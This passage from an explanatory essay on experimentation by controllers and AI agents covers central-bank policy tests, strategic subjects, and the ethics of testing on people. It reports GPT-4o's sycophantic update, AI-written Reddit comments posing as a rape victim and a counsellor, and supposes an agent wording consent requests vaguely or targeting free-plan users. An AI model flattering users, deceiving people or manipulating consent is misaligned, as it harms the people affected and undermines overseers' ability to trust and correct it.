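| Trade-off | 0.5 | 39 | 45 |
| No trade-off | 0.5 | 87 | 93 |
| No trade-off | 0.99 | 97 | 107 |

Across all the cases, experiments shortened the wait by about two years, or 10 per cent. Luck affected the wait far more, since in the first row the middle 80 per cent of runs with experiments took between 149 and 486 quarters.

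The paper's 2007 published version attributes the small gains to random shocks to the economy, which already provide plenty of unintentional experiments. Accidental learning also kept the gains small in the two-period plant that Bar-Shalom and Tse studied. The bank's ordinary policy was informative too, because even a 20 per cent probability of a trade-off led it to vary inflation with unemployment. A bank that was 99 per cent sure there was no trade-off kept planned inflation near zero, and it took about 62 years to discover its mistake with experiments and 67 without.

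Experiments were worth more when the bank put more weight on inflation, up to a point. In the main results, inflation has a tenth of the weight of unemployment. With equal weights, ordinary policy varied inflation less, so deliberate variation added more. With an inflation weight of 16, experiments became too harmful and their value fell again. Cogley and colleagues also found that a bank should experiment with stimulus mainly when unemployment is high. This differs from Wieland's preliminary finding that the incentive to experiment is greatest when policy is roughly on target, but in this model high unemployment is when stimulus would be most useful anyway.

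The economists Alan Blinder and Robert Lucas both thought it was a bad idea to experiment on a real economy just to improve estimates. Blinder wrote that nobody does this, and Lucas wrote that grand social experiments are "best admired at a distance". Cogley and colleagues suggest that both may have suspected that the true model was not among those being considered, or that nobody could give sensible probabilities to the models that were.

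The calculation leaves out most of what a central bank doesn't know. Its two models have exact coefficients, and α is the only unknown. Cogley and colleagues say they have substantially understated the difficulty of the bank's problem if its doubts are broader and vaguer. Their finding that experiments add little is therefore secure only for a bank choosing between two very different theories, one of which is true.

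In the follow-up *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, Cogley, Colacito and colleagues (2008) let the bank doubt both models as well as its own probabilities. The bank then looks for a robust policy, one that keeps the worst possible loss as small as it can (Barlevy, 2010, *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*). Cogley and colleagues report that distrust of the models and distrust of the probabilities change the bank's decisions in different ways. The bank therefore could not work out what to do from a general instruction to be careful under uncertainty.

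A weaker form of Lucas's point also holds. In both models, the public knows the planned rate of inflation but doesn't consider why the bank chose it, so an experimental rise has the same effect as any other. Real firms and unions might expect an experiment to end soon and wait for it to pass, in which case the bank would learn little from it about the effects of a lasting change.

### Subjects with a reason to mislead

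Firms that wait for an experiment to end aren't trying to deceive anyone, but a single customer or a rival agent may have more to gain from influencing what the prober learns. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books in the house to predict students' success. Buying the books changes the measurement but doesn't necessarily make the student more successful.

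A bargaining problem shows how another agent's response affects the value of a probe. One software agent sells a batch of data to another every day for 10. A batch is worth either 15 or 11 to the buyer, with equal probability, and costs the seller nothing. The seller considers asking 12 for one day. If the buyer accepts, the price will stay at 12, and if it refuses, the price will go back to 10.

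With an honest buyer, the probe gains 2 a day if a batch is worth 15, and it loses one sale, worth 10, if a batch is worth 11. If n days remain after the test, the expected gain is

½ × 2(n + 1) − ½ × 10 = n − 4,

so the probe is worth making if at least five days remain.

But suppose the buyer understands the test. If a batch is worth 15 to the buyer, accepting gives it a surplus of 3 a day, or 3(n + 1) in total. Refusing gives it nothing on the first day and 5 on each of the n remaining days, or 5n in total. With ten days remaining, the buyer gets 33 by accepting and 50 by refusing. It should refuse whenever at least two days remain, so it will refuse every test that the seller would have a reason to run.

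If the seller takes the refusal at face value, it concludes that a batch is worth 11. If it understands the buyer, it knows that either type would have refused, so it has lost a sale and learned nothing. On the small plant, a longer run made a larger probe worthwhile, but here a longer run also gives the buyer more reason to hide the answer.

If the seller promised not to use the result, the buyer would have no reason to lie, but the probe would be useless to the seller. The seller could instead test the price on thousands of small customers. Most would answer honestly, because one customer's refusal hardly affects the price they pay later. Probing a crowd is therefore often more reliable than probing one well-informed partner, as long as the customers don't coordinate.

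The buyer also learns from the probe. A test price of 12 suggests to the buyer that the seller thinks its data may be worth more than 10, and the buyer might start looking for another supplier. When both sides learn, each side uses the other's inputs as measurements.

### A model class with room for the learner

A Bayesian agent that expects others to learn has to include learning agents in its model class. Game theorists say its beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some probability to what the others are actually doing. If they give it none, the agent's model is misspecified.

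It is hard for a learner to include another agent of the same kind in its model class. Suppose a learner considers every rival program that needs at most a million steps of computation per move. To plan against all of them, it must work out what each would do, so its own program needs more than a million steps. If two such learners meet, neither has the other in its model class. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help, because planning would then take more than a billion. For a similar reason, AIXI's model class excludes worlds that contain a second AIXI.

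Exact predictions can also contradict each other. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. If each could predict the other with certainty, Ann would choose the same side as Bob and Bob would choose the opposite side from Ann, but the coins can't both match and differ. Their predictions can be consistent only if both players act partly at random.

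*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory of agents that can predict one another consistently. The theory uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which other researchers introduced in 2015. An agent can ask the oracle whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if that program also consults the oracle. When the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. In matching pennies, Ann asks whether Bob will show heads more than half the time, and Bob asks the same about Ann. If the oracle answers both at random with equal odds, each player shows heads half the time and neither prediction is wrong.

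The other main change is that the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent, whereas AIXI's describe an environment outside AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under the grain-of-truth condition, the agent's predictions converge on the truth even if the other agents keep learning. They construct a model class that includes all computable universes and meets this condition.

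An agent can treat its own decisions as evidence about what similar agents will do, which can help it interpret a probe. Suppose two copies of a pricing agent run competing shops. Each shop sells 100 items a day when their prices are equal, and loses 10 sales for every dollar it charges above the other's price. One agent decides to test a price that is 2 dollars higher. If it assumes its rival won't change its price, it expects to sell 80 items. But its copy has the same program and similar data, and may well start the same test on the same day. If it does, both shops still sell 100 items, and both agents could conclude that customers don't care about price. An agent that counted its own decision as evidence about its copy would not make this mistake.

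The theory is a limited guide to real agents. No ordinary computer can run a reflective oracle, and Meulemans and colleagues present their universal agent as an ideal standard. The theory also guarantees only that the agents converge to a state in which each policy is nearly the best response to that agent's own beliefs. As with the dogmatic prior, those beliefs can be wrong about actions that nobody takes. A seller convinced that a price test would start a price war may never run the test, and then nothing it sees will correct its belief.

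### Adding other agents' beliefs to the state

A defender of dual control can reply that none of this contradicts the principle, which would still lead to good decisions in both examples if the model included people's expectations. Feldbaum added unknown parameters to the state of the plant, and a designer can add expectations in the same way. In the inflation example, a fixed effect of surprises and a rule for how expectations change would together explain why the response falls from 0.25 to 0.06. In the bargaining example, the seller's Bellman equation would include the buyer's incentive to refuse, so the seller would not run the test.

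This reply is right, but the computation it requires grows quickly. Cogley and colleagues kept their coefficients fixed because they could not have computed the answer otherwise. Each of their two models has three coefficients in its unemployment equation, and a Gaussian belief about those coefficients takes 3 means and 6 variances and covariances. The two models would have added 18 numbers to a state that had two.

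The number of parameters grows much faster when agents hold beliefs about each other's beliefs. Suppose a seller holds a Gaussian belief about one number, which takes two parameters, a mean and a variance. The buyer doesn't know these two parameters, and a Gaussian belief about them takes 5. The seller's belief about those 5 takes 20, and the buyer's belief about those 20 takes 230. A table over those 230 parameters, with ten grid points for each, would have 10²³⁰ entries. Stopping after a level or two takes less computation, but the model class then excludes an opponent that reasons one level further.

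An agent can avoid this growth when the responders form a crowd. Perdomo and colleagues note that recasting performative prediction as a general reinforcement learning problem would lose much of the structure that makes it tractable. Their map D summarises what thousands of people do without describing what any of them believes. If the map is smooth and changes slowly, a few deliberate variations can reveal its slope, much as test noise does on a linear plant.

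When the seller deals with a few capable agents, it needs knowledge that the probe can't supply. A buyer that refuses a price of 12 might value the batch at 11, or it might be holding out for a lower price because it expects to trade for many more days. The seller can't tell which unless it already knows something about the buyer's plans. A second test doesn't help much, because the buyer has a reason to refuse that one as well. The seller's prior therefore determines what it concludes, as it did for the agent that stopped exploring after one failed try.

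Central banks have partly gone in the opposite direction, towards policies that depend less on having the right model. According to a speech published by the Federal Reserve in April 2024, interest in simple rules grew in the 1990s. Such a rule adjusts the interest rate in response to a few important variables, and supporters argued that it would perform better across different models than a policy optimized for one of them. A published rule also makes Lucas's problem easier to manage, because people can learn the rule and the bank can observe how they behave under it. But the bank then learns only about that rule. To compare it with another, the bank has to switch rules and wait for people to believe the change, and most of the median waits that Cogley and colleagues calculated were longer than ten years.

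## When the probe is an experiment on people

When a central bank switches rules to learn how people respond, those people live with the result for years. When a controller probes a plant, the same party bears the initial loss and gets the later benefit. An input of 3 raises the loss at the first step and lowers it at later ones, so the controller can add up the losses across steps. If each step affects a different person, the same sum trades a greater loss for one person against smaller losses for those who come later.

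### Who pays for the information

Suppose a tutoring program has 1,000 users, and each will take one course. The existing version raises exam scores by 10 points. The developers think a new version has a 20 per cent chance of raising them by 16 and an 80 per cent chance of raising them by only 4, so they expect an average gain of 6.4. The program gives the new version to 50 users, whose results are enough to show which version is better, and then gives the better one to the other 950.

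| Group | Expected change per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 testers | −3.6 | −180 |
| 950 later users | +1.2 | +1,140 |
| All 1,000 | +0.96 | +960 |

A dual controller that maximises the total score runs this test. It would do so even if each tester could expect to lose 22 points, because the total stays positive for any expected loss below 22.8 points per tester. The Bellman equation adds all these changes into one number, which doesn't show who bears them.

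One defence of the test is that nobody knows beforehand who will be picked. With a random draw, each user has a 5 per cent chance of an expected loss of 3.6 points and a 95 per cent chance of an expected gain of 1.2. The test is therefore worth an expected 0.96 points to each user, so all 1,000 might agree to it in advance.

But an agent that only cares about the total has no reason to make the draw fair. If its objective also counts cancelled subscriptions, it does best to experiment on people who have no subscription to cancel. Suppose 100 users are on a free plan and the program picks all its testers from that group. Each free user can then expect to lose 1.2 points and each paying user to gain 1.2, while the total is still 960.

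The person harmed by a probe may not be a user. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses companies that improve self-driving cars with data from cars already on the road. Unlike the cars' owners, pedestrians can't agree to terms of service. In March 2018, an Uber autonomous vehicle on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

### The conditions research ethics sets

Medicine faced this problem long before software did. In 1974, Congress created a commission on research with human subjects after the press revealed that US government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The commission's conclusions, published as the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Belmont Report* (1979), are still the usual starting point for research ethics in the United States.

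The commission applied its principles to informed consent, the assessment of risks and benefits, and the selection of subjects. People must receive the relevant information, understand it and choose freely. Researchers must remove any risk the study doesn't need, and the expected benefits must justify the risks that remain. They must not choose subjects for being easy to reach, in a weak position or easy to manipulate. This rules out the free-plan test, however large its total benefit.

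*The Belmont Report* allows researchers to withhold some information, but only if the study can't work otherwise, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to tell people afterwards where appropriate. The 1974 law that created the commission behind the report also required research institutions to set up independent review boards. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 had already required scientists to end an experiment that seemed likely to injure or kill a subject.

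These conditions can't be traded off against each other like terms in a sum. A larger benefit to later patients can justify more risk, but it can't make up for a lack of consent.

### An exploring algorithm in a hospital

Some clinical trials use an algorithm that explores. In a response-adaptive trial, the chance that the next patient gets a treatment depends on how earlier patients fared. The idea dates to 1933, when William Thompson, with medical treatments in mind, proposed what is now called Thompson sampling.

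*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) used such a design to compare conventional treatment with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in newborns whose lungs were failing. The randomisation worked like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. Each draw decides the next baby's treatment. If the baby survives, the researchers add a ball for the same treatment, and if it dies, they add one for the other.

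The first baby got ECMO and survived, which made the odds two to one that the next baby would get ECMO. The second got conventional treatment and died, which raised the odds to three to one. By the tenth baby, they were ten to one. In all, eleven babies got ECMO and survived, and the one baby given conventional treatment died. An equal split would have put about six babies on conventional treatment.

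The design moved babies away from the apparently worse treatment quickly, but it produced weak evidence. Even if the treatments had been equally good and exactly one of the twelve babies was going to die, there was a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one on conventional treatment. Many doctors were not convinced. A British trial later assigned 185 babies to the two treatments in roughly equal numbers, and its independent monitors stopped recruitment early because ECMO was clearly better. By then, 54 of the 92 babies assigned to conventional care had died, against 30 of the 93 assigned to ECMO. If the first trial had convinced doctors, some of those 54 might have lived. An algorithm that spares its own subjects can produce too little evidence, so that a later trial has to give more people the worse treatment.

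People set the ethical conditions of an adaptive trial rather than deriving them from its loss function. Before the first patient enters, investigators write down the treatments, the assignment rule and the grounds for stopping, and a review board approves them. A separate committee can watch the results as they come in. The algorithm only sets the odds of assigning a patient to each treatment, among treatments that people have already judged acceptable to compare.

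### Three experiments online

Online platforms can run far larger experiments with far less preparation. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether people's moods follow their friends' posts, using 689,003 Facebook users over one week in January 2012. Facebook hid some posts with positive words from one group's News Feeds and some posts with negative words from another's. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden on a given viewing. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar proportion of posts at random.

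When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects. People wrote about 200 words each that week, so the larger change is about one fewer positive word for every five people. That is tiny, but the study counted words and did not measure wellbeing. An average this small could also result from a meaningful effect on a few people and none on most.

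Kramer and colleagues treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although nobody had been told about this study or offered a chance to opt out. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers were based, decided that its review programme did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In July 2014 Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, responded to the criticism in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma accepted that federal rules had not bound Facebook as a private company, but was concerned that its practices may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

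In the second case, the researchers had a review but did not follow its advice. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. A user whose view has shifted awards the commenter a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, describes three randomly assigned kinds of comment.

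| Comments written by | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI given only the post | 17% |
| AI also given guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI trained on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Forum members (comparison) | 3% |

The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it excluded posts that were later deleted. The comparison with forum members was also not randomised, so the gap between 3 and 18 per cent is less reliable than it looks.

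Members of a Reddit forum did not know that an experiment had them arguing with software. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes them as saying that the potential benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. This argument justifies the experiment by its overall benefit, but the researchers making it did not bear the loss.

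The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and gave the team nonbinding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's moderators complained to the university, which replied that it had given the lead researcher a formal warning. The moderators then made the experiment public. Reddit announced that it had banned the accounts and would make legal demands, and the team decided not to publish. The university initially defended the work as valuable and called its risks minimal. Critics said that forum members could no longer assume they were talking to people, a loss that counting deltas would not measure.

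It is also hard to show that such an experiment was necessary. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) studied covert persuasion with 3,160 participants and a custom-built chatbot, without posting fake life stories in a public forum. Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The study measured different things from the Zurich experiment, so it does not refute those results, but it suggests there were other ways to study the question.

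The third case was an ordinary product test. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that such A/B tests, which give different users different versions, track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. On those measures, users seemed to like the new version. The automated evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update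 anyway because of the positive signals from users. It saw by the Sunday that something was wrong and began a full rollback the next day.

The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in training, so the A/B test partly measured whether users liked a model that OpenAI had trained to be liked. More testers would have made that measurement more precise, but would not have shown whether the advice was good for the people who received it or for anyone else in their lives. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) reports on later research in which people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less likely to apologise or make amends.

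### When the software picks the experiment

In all three cases, people decided what to test. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) looked at systems that make this decision themselves. They argued that autonomous experimentation raises questions the Facebook controversy had not covered, about the design of such systems, their effects on users and whether the usual safeguards still work. They thought these questions were urgent because such systems could end up running services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* draws on their paper when it compares the risks of exploration to those of releasing an untested system, and describes justifying such risks as an ethical dilemma.

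The usual safeguards are hard to apply to the tutoring program. A review board can examine one test on 50 users. But if the program chooses a new exercise for every user every few minutes and learns from each answer, there is no single experiment to submit, and no person decides to give the next user an exercise that is expected to be worse. The program may also learn to try exercises it is uncertain about mostly on one kind of user, without being told to.

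The opposing argument is that people are subjects of an experiment with or without a test. A company that releases a new version untested exposes everyone to it, and learns less because it has nobody to compare them with. Suppose the tutoring developers were more optimistic, gave the new version a 60 per cent chance of being better, and would release it at once if they didn't test it. Releasing it would carry a 40 per cent chance that all 1,000 users lose 6 points, while a test would put only 50 users at that risk. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018) cites earlier work by Puschmann and Bozdag, who stress that online experiments are everywhere and often benefit the people in them.

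*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, who often judged a randomised comparison of two policies less appropriate than imposing either one on everybody. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls objecting to the test but not to the untested policy "the A/B illusion".

This argument is strong when the alternative to a test is an untested release, but weaker for the kind of probe that makes dual control different from ordinary caution. In the first version of the tutoring example, the developers expected the new version to be worse, and without a test everyone would have kept the old one. Medical researchers often require equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. A controller held to that standard could choose between options that looked about equally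 good, but it could not give someone an option it expected to be worse in order to learn from the result. On the small plant, that would rule out the probe with an input of 3.

### What EU law now requires

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for companies that test high-risk AI systems on people outside a laboratory. It applies to the kinds of systems listed in Annex III, such as software for hiring or credit scoring (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, a law firm's copy of the original text). The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* summarises the main conditions. The company must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, get the authority's approval and register the test. If the authority does not answer within thirty days, the test counts as approved unless national law requires explicit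 approval.

Tests can run for six months and can be extended once by the same length, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, subjects must give free and informed consent before they take part, after learning about the test's nature, aims and any inconvenience. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The main exception is law enforcement tests, which can go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the test and the subjects suffer no negative effect.

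Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. But as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including testing requirements* notes, its new dates are for Chapter III of the Act, and the testing rules are in Chapter VI. The amendment also widened the testing rules, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August as the date for that extension too. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests of AI in certain other regulated products, including cars and aircraft.

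Articles 60 and 61 probably wouldn't have covered any of the three online experiments, even if they had applied at the time. Ranking friends' posts, arguing on a forum and updating a general chatbot are not obviously on the high-risk list. The rules also depend on a company being able to describe its test before starting it.

### Consent as a constraint

A dual controller can account for part of this. Let C be the set of actions that the person affected at time t has agreed to. The Bellman equation stays the same, except that the controller chooses its input only from C, so it still accounts for the value of information from permitted actions. If 200 of the 1,000 tutoring users volunteer for the test, the program can pick its 50 testers at random from those 200. The controller can also exclude actions that would push any one person's expected loss above a limit, though this protection is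 only as reliable as its estimate of that loss.

Consent has to be a constraint here, not a penalty. Suppose the designer subtracts 100 points for each unwilling tester, or 5,000 if all 50 are unwilling. With 1,000 users, the test gains only 960 points before the penalty, so the program does not run it. With 10,000 users, the test gains 11,760 points, more than the penalty, so the program runs it on people who refused.

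The constraint prevents the developers from learning some things. Volunteers may be keener than other students, so a version that works for them may not work for others. If nobody volunteers, the developers do not find out whether the new version is better. Researchers already accept both losses when they ask for consent.

The constraint is harder to apply meaningfully when the agent designs its own experiments. Bartlett's urn could assign only two treatments, and doctors could describe both to the parents. A dual controller chooses each probe after seeing the result of the last one, so it can describe only a range of possible probes in advance. For a tutoring program with a fixed set of exercises, that range could be quite specific. For an agent that can write messages, change prices and run code, a range wide enough to be useful leaves people knowing very little about what they are agreeing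 to. Neither they nor the agent can account for effects outside the agent's model class.

The agent also has a reason to influence people's answers, because each consent enlarges C and the Bellman equation assigns a value to that. If a clear request would bring in 30 volunteers and a vague one 60, the agent does better with the vague one. Somebody else therefore has to write the request, and the agent must not be able to alter the record of who agreed. The record also has to be true. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces an instruction from the Zurich study, given to the model that profiled the forum's users, which said those users had given informed consent. They had not, and the model could not have checked this from the posts it received.

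A reviewer can still approve limits for an agent that experiments: which people it may involve, which actions it may try on them, how much any one of them may lose, and who can stop it. But no limit replaces a person who judges whether a particular test should happen. OpenAI could have listened to the testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off, even though they had no measurement to support them. If an agent had chosen its own tests and judged them by user ratings, there would have been no testers to raise that concern.
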